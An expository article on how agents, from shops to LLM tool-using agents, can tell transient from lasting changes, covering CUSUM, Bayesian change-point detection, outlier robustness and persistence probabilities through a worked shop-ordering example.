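# How autonomous agents should act when a change may be temporary or lasting

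## The decision problem and a worked case

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Conditions can change while the agent works, as when sales fall, a supplier raises its price or a piece of software stops responding. Some of these changes reverse completely within hours or days and others last, and the agent often has to act before it can know which kind it is facing. For example, a shop sees the same fall in takings in the first week whether its customers are away on holiday or have switched to a new supermarket. It does best to change nothing in the first case, but should cut its orders in the second.

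This is a separate problem from noticing that something has changed, because the results of an action come later. Whether to cut orders depends on what people will buy next month, and today's sales matter only as a clue to that. Much of statistical theory assumes an answer. Classical change-point detection looks for the change point, the moment when the process generating the observations changes, and it assumes the change is permanent, as *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) notes. *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes* (Baron and Malov, 2021) assumes the opposite, that the old conditions will certainly return. An agent that sees sales fall can't be sure of either.

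### Why the first evidence fits both

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, made the difficulty exact. They describe an event that hits a series of measurements and moves it by an amount ω. After k further periods, the effect that remains is

ω × δᵏ

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the effect dies away. With δ = 0 the event spoils one measurement and is gone. With δ = 1 the series stays at its new level for good. Values in between give a temporary change that fades; Chen and Liu recommend 0.7 for picking such changes out, which leaves about a quarter of the effect after four periods. At the moment of the event itself, though, k is 0 and the effect is ω whatever δ may be. So if the event falls on the latest measurement, the estimate of its size comes out the same under every reading, and no test on the series can tell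 the types apart.

Waiting for more data helps, as does knowledge from outside the series, such as a record of how similar changes turned out or a notice giving the end date of the roadworks outside the shop. A more sophisticated statistic would not help, because the data so far contain no information about whether the change will last.

### Noise, transient change and lasting change

Some surprises are just noise, the variation that occurs even when conditions are stable. If a shop's daily sales follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 items and a standard deviation of 20, the shop will sell 80 or fewer on about one day in six even though nothing has changed.

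A transient change is a real change in the process that reverses without the agent doing anything. Baron and Malov's example is the wholesale price of electricity in the eastern United States. When a power plant closes or the weather turns extreme, the price jumps for several hours to several days, then returns to its old pattern. A lasting change, or regime shift, lasts at least as long as the agent's decision matters.

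Everyday language blurs the difference between noise, transient change and lasting change. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) point out that "changing" can refer to any variation in what an agent observes, whereas the technical term "non-stationary" means that the process behind the observations itself changes, so what the agent has learned about the results of its actions may no longer hold. Noise is variation in a stationary process, while transient and lasting changes both make the process non-stationary. Even a very good rule for separating change from noise therefore doesn't determine how long the change will last.

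The size of a surprise also doesn't show whether a change will last. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, had people place a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon. In some rounds the cannon occasionally jumped to a new aim and stayed there. In others its aim only drifted, but an occasional stray ball landed anywhere on the circle. A ball that lands far from the shield is a reason to move the shield a long way if the cannon has jumped, but to leave it almost where it was if the ball is a stray. On the whole, greater surprise went with more learning in the rounds with jumps and less learning in the rounds with strays. But the participants had help that a shopkeeper lacks, because jumps and strays came in separate rounds and they had practised with the cannon in view.

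Whether a change counts as lasting also depends on the decision. Suppose roadworks keep customers away for six weeks. The fall in sales is lasting for tomorrow's bread order, because it will outlive the bread, but transient for a five-year lease. An agent making both decisions should classify the same fall differently for each, and it need not ask whether the old conditions will ever return. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) applies this reasoning to the stock market. Rising and falling markets alternate, but so slowly that an investor with one decision to make can, and probably should, treat a new regime as permanent.

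### The shop

One invented case illustrates each step of the decision. An agent orders stock for a shop, where daily sales average 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Then the average falls to 80, while the standard deviation stays the same.

Of the similar falls the shop has seen before, 30% proved lasting (the base rate). The other 70% were transient, with a half-life of 5 days, so half of the transient falls still under way on any given day end within the next five days. A quarter of transient falls therefore last more than ten days, and one in sixteen lasts more than twenty. Unlike the fading changes in Chen and Liu's model, a transient fall in the shop ends abruptly. Sales average 80 until it ends and 100 afterwards.

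The agent holds a supply contract that suits the old level of sales, which it can cancel permanently. Cancelling is a commitment, an action that is hard or impossible to undo. If the fall in sales is lasting, cancelling gains 20, since the shop stops paying for goods it cannot sell. If the fall is temporary, cancelling loses 60, since the customers return and the shop has to buy on worse terms. Both figures are relative to keeping the contract, and the unit of money does not matter. The agent may also keep the contract today and cancel later.

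Real agents seldom have numbers this firm. A shop may have seen only four or five such falls and may have no clear idea what it would cost to replace a cancelled contract. The agent in this case has these numbers so that its only uncertainty is whether this particular fall will last.

### Two ways to be wrong

The agent can over-react by treating a transient change as lasting, or under-react by treating a lasting change as transient. The table gives the cost of each outcome in the shop, compared with taking the better action.

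| | The fall is transient | The fall is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels | 60 (over-reaction) | 0 |
| The agent keeps the contract | 0 | 20 (under-reaction) |

Massey and Wu give a business example of each, though their definition of over-reaction is slightly wider and includes reacting to noise. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers moving resources into an X-ray-based manufacturing method, took this for a fundamental shift in the technology, and committed significant resources of its own, but the shift did not come. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn thought the mountain bike was a fad and was slow to build one. It lost its lead in the American market as a result, and the delay contributed to its later bankruptcy. Massey and Wu rightly warn against reading too much into such stories. The managers had to decide without knowing how the changes would turn out,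 as we now do. A sensible decision can end badly, and neither story includes the odds the managers faced.

No rule removes both errors. On the day a fall begins, the evidence is the same whether or not the fall will last. An agent that always cancels on this evidence over-reacts in 70 of every 100 falls, while one that never cancels under-reacts in 30. Cancelling at random does not help either. An agent that cancels with probability a over-reacts to a share a of the transient falls and under-reacts to a share 1 − a of the lasting ones, so the two shares always add up to 1.

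Later evidence improves matters but does not cure them. Let e stand for any record of sales that the agent might have in hand when it decides, and let a(e) be the probability that it cancels on seeing that record. The two error rates then add up to

1 − Σ a(e) × [P(e | lasting) − P(e | transient)]

where the sum runs over all possible records. The agent makes this total as small as it can by cancelling on exactly those records that are likelier under a lasting fall. To bring it down to zero, though, there would have to be no record at all that could arise under both. The shop offers no such luck, since a transient fall can run for twenty days, or forty, and look like a lasting one throughout. The total is also a poor target in itself, because over-reaction costs the shop three times as much as under-reaction and transient falls are the commoner kind.

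An agent faces the same tension one step earlier, when it has to tell a change from noise. Baron and Malov's test reports a change once the evidence for it passes a threshold, and a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more changes.

Waiting is often the right response. Keeping a contract for now, for example, has option value because the agent can still cancel it once it knows more. But if the change is lasting, each day of waiting is usually a small under-reaction.

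Evidence from people suggests that agents may over-react to change in some settings and under-react in others, in which case a general push towards caution or boldness would not correct them. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen asked students to forecast demand in a task much like the shop's, in which some shocks to demand were temporary and others permanent. Each new forecast is the old one plus some fraction of the latest error, and the best fraction depends on the mix of shocks. In the stable setting, where all the shocks were temporary, the best fraction was 0 but the students used 0.39, so they over-reacted. In the unstable setting, where large permanent shocks dominated, the best fraction was 0.94 but they used 0.70, so they under-reacted. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, repeated both conditions with 274 students at two American universities.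 The fractions were 0.37 and 0.29 in the stable setting and 0.79 on both campuses in the unstable one, somewhat nearer the optimum but wrong in the same directions.

Massey and Wu found a similar pattern when people judged whether coloured balls were still coming from the same urn. They attribute it to what they call system neglect, in which people attend mostly to the signal they see and too little to the system that produced it, meaning how noisy the signals are and how often the regime changes. If they are right, telling such a forecaster to react less would help in the stable setting and do harm in the unstable one.

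### A tool that stops working

Much recent work on the problem concerns LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. An LLM agent is such a model working towards a goal over many steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service, and reads their results. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, describes AI agents more broadly, by how far they work without human oversight, plan towards high-level goals, act on the world directly and cope with loosely specified instructions.

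Some autonomous agents already order stock. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports on a café in Stockholm where an agent built on Google's Gemini model ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others. A member of the company behind the experiment suspected that the agent was losing track of its earlier orders, so these errors aren't evidence that it misjudged a change. The café does show that the shop case is plausible.

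For an LLM agent, a failed tool call is the everyday equivalent of a fall in sales. The agent can call the tool again, switch to another, or stop and tell the user. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) explain in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the failure reaches the model only as text in the record of its work so far. Sometimes that text is a good guide to how long the failure will last. A web service that returns error 503 may well work on the next attempt, but error 403, when it means the agent lacks permission, will recur however often the agent repeats the request.

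Sometimes the text of an error message doesn't show whether a fault is temporary or lasting. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the same message can mean that one call failed or that the tool is gone for the rest of the task. A retry clears the temporary fault, but the permanent one requires another tool or, if none exists, an orderly stop. At the first error, the agent can't yet tell which fault it faces, just as the shop can't tell on the first day of the fall whether it will last. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) includes a third possibility, in which the tool still runs but an update has changed what its commands do, and the agent has to tell this apart from a passing timeout.

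The agent has one advantage over the shop because it can often find out within a few seconds by trying again. Retrying is riskier when the call has an outside effect, such as making a payment. After a timeout, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studies this situation, in which retrying may duplicate the action and not retrying may leave the task undone.

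Over-reacting to a failed tool can also affect later tasks. In one trial in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), Mistral Large 4 picked the better of two tools for synchronising a database, and the tool failed by chance. The model then wrote itself a lesson for future use, which was to switch to the other tool immediately after a failure of this kind, even if the failed tool has the better record. This is the same mistake as cancelling the contract on the first bad day, and the written lesson carries it into every later task in which the agent consults its notes. One trial is not enough to tell how often agents write such lessons.

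## Detecting that something has changed

A single bad day is weak evidence of change, so an agent that reacted to every one would mostly react to noise. Waiting for one extreme day is slow, because a modest fall rarely produces one. The usual solution is to add up evidence over many days and report a change once the total is large enough. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces both approaches to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control chart compares each measurement separately with fixed limits. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, also uses earlier measurements.

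### The CUSUM rule

The agent first converts each day's sales, x, into a score for how much better a fall explains them than normal trading does. The score is the log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₀ is the probability density of x when sales average 100 and f₁ is its density when they average 80. With a standard deviation of 20 in both cases, this comes to

[(x − 100)² − (x − 80)²] / (2 × 20²) = (90 − x)/20

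A day with 70 sales scores 1 and a day with 110 scores −1. The score averages −0.5 before sales fall and +0.5 afterwards.

If the agent knew when a fall might have begun, it could simply add up the scores from that day on. It doesn't know, so it uses whichever starting day gives the largest total. A short recursion finds that total without a search:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + (90 − xₙ)/20), with W₀ = 0

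The agent reports a change when W reaches a threshold h. Suppose the shop sells 104, 76, 98, 70 and 82 items on five successive days. The scores are −0.7, 0.7, −0.4, 1.0 and 0.4, and W takes the values 0, 0.7, 0.3, 1.3 and 1.7.

Without the reset at zero, a hundred normal days would take the sum to about −50, and a real fall would need another hundred days to bring it back to zero. The reset also helps estimate when the change began. Baron and Malov show that the most likely starting point is the last zero before the sum's peak. If the sum was last at zero on day 29 and has climbed to the threshold by day 40, the fall most likely began on day 30.

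This recipe does not require normal distributions. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of calls when it works properly and on 90% when it is broken. A failed call scores log(0.90/0.05), about 2.9, and a successful one scores about −2.3. Two failures in a row take the sum past 5.

### What the threshold controls

With h = 5, the shop's agent needs about ten days to detect a fall, because the sum climbs by 0.5 a day on average. In general, the detection delay is roughly h/D, where D is the average score after the change. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart using data.

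The mean time between false alarms is at least eʰ days, or about 148 days for h = 5. The proof uses a sum of likelihood ratios, one for the data since each possible starting day. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that while nothing has changed, this sum grows by exactly 1 a day on average. When CUSUM raises an alarm, at least one of the ratios is eʰ or more, so the sum is too. Because the sum grows by 1 a day on average, the mean number of days before a false alarm must also be at least eʰ.

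The true figure is much higher than this bound, at about 950 days for the shop according to an approximation in *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (Wu and Siegmund, 2022). The paper's simulations suggest that the approximation is a little optimistic for CUSUM. The table uses this approximation for three thresholds, and its last column gives the share of the shop's transient falls that have ended by the time an average alarm would come.

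| Threshold h | Guaranteed days between false alarms | Approximate actual days | Approximate delay in days | Transient falls already over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 130 | 6 | 56% |
| 5 | 148 | 950 | 10 | 75% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 7,000 | 14 | 86% |

Raising h by one unit adds about two days of delay and multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by 2.7. This is worthwhile at first, but becomes less so once false alarms are already rare, since each further day of delay still does as much harm as the last.

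Could a cleverer rule do better? Gary Lorden answered this in 1971, for the case where the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible run of data. His measure of delay is

sup Eₙ[(T − n)⁺ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁]

where T is the day of the alarm, Eₙ is the average when the change comes on day n, and the supremum runs over all days n and all earlier data. Suppose a rule must go at least γ days between false alarms on average. Lorden proved that for large γ the smallest achievable delay is about (log γ)/D, and that CUSUM with h = log γ achieves it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure, for any γ of at least 1. For CUSUM the worst moment is simply one when the sum stands at zero, so the shop's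 ten days is already a worst-case average.

Shewhart's chart, which uses only today's sales, is much slower. To go 950 days between false alarms, it could signal only when sales were about 38 items or fewer. After the fall to 80, a day that bad comes only once in about 53 days.

These guarantees assume that the agent knows both distributions, that the days are independent and that the change is permanent. A real shop is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

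### Bayesian detection

CUSUM makes no use of how often changes happen. Albert Shiryaev's rule does, and its output is a probability rather than a score. Let ρ be the chance that a change begins on any given day, and p the agent's current probability that one has already happened. Each day the agent first allows for a new change and then weighs the day's data:

q = p + (1 − p)ρ
new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

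Here L is the day's likelihood ratio, which is e^((90 − x)/20) in the shop. If ρ is 1% and the agent starts from p = 0, five straight days of 70 sales raise p to 3%, 9%, 24%, 47% and then 71%. The same five days bring the CUSUM to exactly 5.

The agent reports a change when p passes a threshold A, and the chance that this alarm comes before any change is at most 1 − A. Among all rules that meet a given limit on this chance, Shiryaev's has the shortest average delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule for a shift of one standard deviation and ρ = 1%, the same values as in the shop. With A = 0.9, the alarm came before the change in 6% of runs and the average delay was 8.9 days. With A = 0.99, the figures were 0.6% and 13.9 days.

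The agent can also rely too much on its prior. For small error rates α, the delay is roughly |log α| / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|). In the shop, D is 0.5 and |log(1 − ρ)| is only 0.01, so detection depends mostly on the sales data. If changes were common and the data very noisy, the agent would report a change mainly because enough time had passed.

Shiryaev's p is the probability that a change has happened. Even when p is 99%, the change may be temporary. The rule also requires the agent to know what sales will look like after the change. Adams and MacKay (2007) removed this requirement in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last change point. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Fearnhead and Liu with finding the same method independently.

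Each new observation updates the run lengths in two ways. Let π(r) be the probability of today's observation given only the data from the last r days, and let H be the hazard rate, the chance that a run of this length ends now. Then

P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)
P(run restarts at 0) ∝ Σ P(r) × π(r) × H

where the sum covers all previous run lengths, and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To forecast tomorrow's sales, it averages the forecasts from all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. After a clear break, the long runs forecast badly and lose weight, and the agent stops relying on old data without ever having to declare a change. The work grows with the length of the record, but Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is below a small limit such as 1 in 10,000.

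The hazard rate represents the agent's beliefs about duration. If the gaps between changes follow a geometric distribution with mean λ, the hazard is always 1/λ. Adams and MacKay used λ = 250 trading days for the volatility of the Dow Jones share index between 1972 and 1975, and 1,000 weeks for British coal-mining disasters. But a constant hazard suits the shop poorly, because 1% a day may be right for normal trading while the shop's transient falls end at a rate of about 13% a day. An agent that used 1% throughout would expect every fall to last a hundred days.

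The model also treats the averages before and after a change as independent. When a temporary fall in sales ends, it therefore detects a second change and has to estimate the old average of 100 again from scratch. Hidden Markov models avoid this because they represent the process as moving among states, including back to earlier ones. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) presents a recent version that is also robust to outliers.

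*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments* applies the run-length method to an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Such an agent gets no data on an option it has stopped choosing, so no detection method can show that the option has recovered unless the agent tries it again.

### When the change may end

A short average delay is of little use if the change ends before the alarm. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes this objection to the classical criteria for cases where a late detection is as bad as a missed one. CUSUM can even signal a fall after it has ended. If the sum is at 4 when the customers return, it needs about eight normal days to get back to zero, and one bad day early in that period can trigger the alarm.

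An alarm during a transient fall is not a false alarm, because sales did change, but it can lead the agent to over-react. The delay before an alarm gives some protection against this. With h = 5, the alarm comes on day 10 on average. By then, 75% of the shop's transient falls are over, while all the lasting ones are still under way. Lasting falls therefore make up a larger share of the falls that reach the threshold than of all falls. However, the sum sometimes reaches 5 well before day 10, and somewhat more than a quarter of transient falls still set off an alarm.

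This filter depends on the noise in the data, so raising h is an unreliable way to strengthen it. If the standard deviation of daily sales were 10 instead of 20, D would be 2, the delay at h = 5 would shrink to two and a half days, and only 29% of transient falls would be over by then. The agent would notice falls sooner but screen out fewer of the transient ones, even though the falls themselves had not changed. An agent that wants to wait for transient falls to pass should set the waiting time directly, using what it knows about how long they last.

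Some methods detect the end of a change as well as its start. For a single transient change, Baron and Malov estimate both dates by finding the stretch over which the unreset sum of scores rises most. For repeated changes, their procedure follows each alarm with a mirror-image sum to detect the recovery. In the shop, the agent would add (x − 90)/20 each day and report a recovery when that sum passed its own threshold. The procedure limits both the probability of a false alarm and the probability of a false report of recovery. However, it is no quicker than ordinary CUSUM, and with the same threshold the agent would learn of a recovery about ten days late. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) addresses a similar problem, using Bayesian methods to detect both change points and stretches of data that are abnormal as a group.

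The best rule for detecting a temporary change depends on the agent's goal. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* aims for the highest chance of catching a change on its first observation. Shewhart's rule is then optimal, since only the latest observation can carry evidence of the change. Wu and Siegmund instead measured how often a rule catches a signal before it ends. They set CUSUM and three other rules to a 1% chance of a false report in any 20 observations, and ran 50,000 simulations of each case. A moving average did best when its window matched the length of the signal, but its performance depended heavily on that match. An exponentially weighted average, which moves 5% of the way towards each new observation, did as well as a rule that searched over many windows. They recommend the exponentially weighted average when the length of the signal is unknown.

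### Changes in phases and changes to ignore

A lasting change can begin with a temporary phase. When a power line fails, the network passes through several short-lived states before it settles. Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, study this case, in which the system never returns to normal and an alarm in any phase is correct. The method keeps one running sum per phase:

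Ωᵢ(today) = max(0, Ω₁(yesterday), …, Ωᵢ(yesterday)) + today's score for phase i

The agent raises an alarm when any of the sums passes the threshold. Suppose a rival shop opens with deep discounts that cut sales to 60, and sales settle at 80 when the discounts end. Evidence collected in the first sum can carry over to the second, so the agent doesn't have to start again when the discounts stop. The agent needs to know what each phase looks like, but not how long it lasts. Zou and colleagues prove that a weighted version of the method approaches the best possible delay as phases grow longer and false alarms rarer, whatever the durations are.

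Other changes are real but irrelevant. In *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, Lau and Tay (2019) use the example of a vibration sensor on a motor bearing. The readings change both when the motor goes from idle to active, which is a nuisance change, and when the bearing fails, which is the critical change. Their rule compares the best explanation of the readings that includes a failure with the best one that does not, which may include a nuisance change at any time. In their simulations, this rule did better than a two-stage approach that detects whichever change comes first, identifies it, and then looks for the other. In the two-stage approach, a mistake in the first stage carries over into the second.

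This works only if the two kinds of change look different. To save computation, the rule checks only starting dates within a recent window. For high thresholds, the window must be longer than the threshold divided by I, the smallest divergence between any failure distribution and any no-failure distribution. In the shop, suppose holidays lower average sales by 10 and a new rival lowers them by 20. A rival's arrival is hardest to distinguish from a holiday, with an I of 0.125, so a threshold of 5 requires more than 40 days of data. If only the rival were possible, 10 days would be enough. If holidays also lowered sales by 20, I would be zero and no window would be long enough. The shop's transient and lasting falls have this problem because both take average sales to 80.

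### Single outliers

One freak observation can raise a CUSUM as much as a week of ordinary evidence. If a burst pipe closes the shop for a day, the zero sales add 4.5 to the sum, so a sum that already stood at 0.5 reaches the threshold at once.

*Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) shows that this weakness is widespread. It studies methods that divide a series into segments by minimizing a total, which combines a loss for how badly each observation fits its segment's level with a penalty β for every segment. If the loss can grow without limit, a sufficiently extreme observation always gets its own segment, because two extra penalties add less to the total than the bad fit would. The paper proposes the biweight loss, which is the squared error capped at K². An outlier then adds at most K² to the total, and every segment must contain more than β/K²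 observations.

The capped method detects changes only after a delay. Fearnhead and Rigaill tested it on measurements from a probe in a borehole, where jumps mark new layers of rock. The series includes outliers from short malfunctions of the probe, though Adams and MacKay had used a version without them. A squared-error method mistook malfunctions for new layers, while the capped method found all the obvious changes and flagged none of the malfunctions. With Fearnhead and Rigaill's settings, a segment needed at least 18 measurements, and the capped method took 21 to 27 measurements to detect each change except the last, which took 40. It would also dismiss a real change that lasted fewer than 18 measurements as a group of outliers.

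A simpler remedy for the shop is to cap each day's score, say at 1.5, so that sales below 60 count as 60. An alarm then needs at least four days of data. The cap lowers the average score after a real fall from 0.5 to about 0.42, which lengthens the delay in detecting it from 10 days to about 12. That seems acceptable for a shop that sometimes has to close. However, Fearnhead and Rigaill point out that a capped sum treats a run of wildly different low values just like a run of similar ones, although only the similar ones look like a new level.

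Newer studies develop robust rules with firmer guarantees. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) reports that cumulative-sum methods often fail when extreme values are common, derives lower limits on the detection delay for any rule, and gives an optimal procedure for a single series. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) derives an update formula that is provably robust to outliers and to errors in the measurement model. In its experiments, the formula performs at least as well as existing robust filters with much less computation.

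### Choosing the settings

The mean time between false alarms is an awkward basis for choosing a threshold, because an early alarm can be fairly likely even when the mean is long. With h = 5, the shop averages 950 days between false alarms but still has about a 32% chance of at least one in a year. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) provides a fast way to compute a threshold from the probability of any false alarm over a fixed period. Limiting that probability to 5% over 365 days gives the shop a threshold of about 7.6 and a delay of about 15 days. If the threshold is too low, the agent will report changes that don't show up in the following weeks, and if it is too high, alarms will be reliable but will come long after the estimated starting dates.

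CUSUM also needs an assumed size of change. The shop's version is built for a fall of 20 items and divides good days from bad ones at 90. If sales settle at 90, the average score is zero and the sum takes about 38 days to reach 5. Stock left over week after week while the sum stays low is a sign of this problem. An agent could build the rule for a fall of 10 instead, but it would then take 13 days rather than 10 to detect a fall of 20. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) removes the need to choose a size by tracking all sizes at once, and its method can also use the biweight loss. *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (2024) studies the rule when its assumed distributions differ from the real ones.

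If a rule uses a window that is too long, the agent will also miss brief changes that are obvious on a chart of daily sales, and if the window is too short, it will miss small changes that are plain in the monthly totals. In Wu and Siegmund's comparison, a 10-observation average had to move by one standard deviation to trigger a report, while a 50-observation average had to move by only 0.4 standard deviations. For the shop, those are falls of 20 and 8 items. The long window is better for small, lasting falls. But a fall of 20 items that lasts 20 days lowers the 50-day average by just 8, so the agent may well miss it.

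The baseline may be the easiest setting to get wrong. If normal sales average 95 but the agent uses a baseline of 100, the time between false alarms drops from about 950 days to about 140. Frequent alarms and a sum that seldom returns to zero are both signs of this error. The agent could correct it by constantly re-estimating the baseline from recent sales, but this is risky because after a lasting fall the estimate would follow sales down and the agent might never report the change.

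## Estimating whether the change will last

After an alarm, the agent knows that sales have probably fallen but not whether they will recover. To decide about the contract, it needs the persistence probability, which is its current probability that the fall is lasting. In the shop, the length of the fall helps the agent estimate this, but the level of sales doesn't. The longer sales stay low, the more likely the fall is to be lasting, because a temporary fall would probably have ended by then.

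### Evidence from elapsed time

Suppose the shop had 1,000 falls like this one. At the base rate of 30%, 300 would be lasting and 700 transient. By day 10, two half-lives have passed, so 175 of the transient falls would still be under way, along with all 300 lasting ones. Of the 475 falls still under way, 63% would be lasting.

The same count works for any change. Let π be the base rate and S(t) the share of transient changes that last beyond t days. If a change is still in force after t days, Bayes' rule gives

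P(lasting) = π / (π + (1 − π) × S(t))

The denominator is the share of all changes that would still be in force, and the numerator is the share that are lasting. The odds that a change is lasting are π/(1 − π) divided by S(t). With a half-life of five days, the odds that the shop's fall is lasting start at 3 to 7 and double every five days.

The table compares this with a second, heavy-tailed pattern, S(t) = 1/(1 + t/5), in which a few transient falls last a very long time.

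| Days since the fall began | Transient falls still under way (half-life of 5 days) | Persistence probability | Transient falls still under way (heavy-tailed) | Persistence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.46 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.63 | 33% | 0.56 |
| 15 | 13% | 0.77 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 6% | 0.87 | 20% | 0.68 |
| 30 | 2% | 0.96 | 14% | 0.75 |

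When the probability that the fall is lasting reaches 0.75, the expected gain from cancelling the contract (0.75 × 20) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 60). The agent reaches that probability after about 14 days in the first case and 30 in the second. Half of all transient falls end by day 5 in both cases, so a shop that knows only how long a typical fall lasts can't tell which case it is in. It would have to look at its longest falls, which are also its rarest. Out of 20 past transient falls, about one would have lasted more than 20 days in the first case and four in the second, so a short record can easily fit either.

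Heavy tails arise naturally when transient falls have different causes. Suppose each fall ends at its own constant daily rate, and the rates vary between falls according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. The durations of the falls then follow the heavy-tailed curve exactly. Falls with fast rates end early, so most of those that remain have slow rates. Half of the transient falls still under way on day 10 will last at least another 15 days, compared with another five days under a fixed half-life, regardless of how long the falls have already lasted. An agent that is unsure how long transient changes last should therefore be slower to conclude from elapsed time that a change is lasting.

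### When sales are noisy

The formula assumes that the agent knows when the fall began and that it is still going on. The shop's agent knows neither, because daily sales have a standard deviation of 20 items. A hidden Markov model can deal with both problems by keeping a probability for each of three states: normal trading, a transient fall and a lasting fall.

Suppose a new fall begins after 1% of normal days. Each night, 0.7% of the probability on normal trading moves to the transient state and 0.3% to the lasting state, in line with the base rate. About 12.9% of the probability on the transient state returns to normal, given a half-life of five days. No probability leaves the lasting state. In the morning, the agent multiplies the probabilities of both low states by the day's likelihood ratio, e^((90 − x)/20), and rescales all three probabilities to add up to 1. Here is the update for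 a day when the shop sells 70 items, which makes the ratio about 2.7.

| | Normal | Transient | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the overnight step | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| After sales of 70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The bad day made a transient fall and a lasting fall more likely by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities didn't change. A day with 110 sales would have left the same ratio. The ratio changed only in the overnight step, when some of the probability of a transient fall moved back to normal. If the two kinds of fall lowered sales by different amounts, each would have its own likelihood ratio, and the sales figures would help distinguish them.

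Noise delays the agent's conclusion. Suppose the agent starts certain that trading is normal and then sees exactly 80 sales every day. Its probability of a lasting fall is 0.07 on day 5, 0.35 on day 10 and 0.62 on day 15, and it reaches 0.75 on day 19, five days later than if the agent had known about the fall from the start. Real sales would scatter around 80, so the date would vary. The filter assumes a constant half-life, so for heavy-tailed falls the agent needs at least two transient states, one that ends quickly and one that ends slowly.

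### When the level can move by any amount

The shop's sales have only two levels, but many quantities shift a little all the time. In 1960 the economist John Muth studied a series made up of a permanent part and a transitory part. Each period the permanent part moves by a random amount and stays there, while the transitory part affects one period only. The best estimate of the permanent part follows a simple rule:

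new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

Milton Friedman had already used this kind of weighted average to model how people judge their long-run income, and Muth worked out when it is the best forecast. The gain K is the share of each surprise that the agent should treat as permanent. It depends only on q, the variance of the permanent movements divided by the variance of the noise.

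To find K, measure variances in units of the noise and let P be the uncertainty about the level just before an observation. The best weight on the observation is K = P/(P + 1). Using the observation cuts the uncertainty to K, and the next permanent movement adds q, so in the long run P = K + q. Substituting this gives K² + qK = q, and hence

K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

K is 0.27 when the variance of level changes is a tenth of the noise variance, and 0.62 when the two are equal. An agent can estimate both variances from past data. The covariance between one day's change and the next is the negative of the noise variance, and the variance of the daily changes is the variance of level changes plus twice the noise variance.

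This gain is the fraction that Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen measured in their students' demand forecasts, so we can work out what value of q the students seem to have assumed. In the stable setting no shock was permanent, but their gain of 0.39 would have been right for a q of about 0.25. In the unstable setting, the best gain of 0.94 corresponds to a q of nearly 15, and their 0.70 to a q of only 1.6. They acted as though the two settings were far more alike than they were. *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, the original paper on the experiment, reports that these errors did more harm in the stable settings.

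Muth's rule would estimate the shop's long-run sales poorly, because it is designed for transitory shocks that last one period, and the shop's temporary falls last for days. With a gain of 0.27, ten days of sales at 80 would lower the estimated permanent level to about 81, as if the fall were almost certainly lasting. But on day 10 the probability that the fall is lasting is only 0.63, so expected long-run sales are about 87.

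### Evidence other than elapsed time

The agent can often learn faster from other clues than from waiting. A clue multiplies the odds that the change is lasting by its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the clue with a lasting change divided by the probability of seeing it with a transient one. Suppose a rival has announced a new store nearby, and such announcements accompany 60% of lasting falls but only 10% of transient ones. The ratio is 6, which raises the persistence probability from 0.30 to 0.72 on the first day. From elapsed time alone, the agent would need almost 13 days to reach 0.72.

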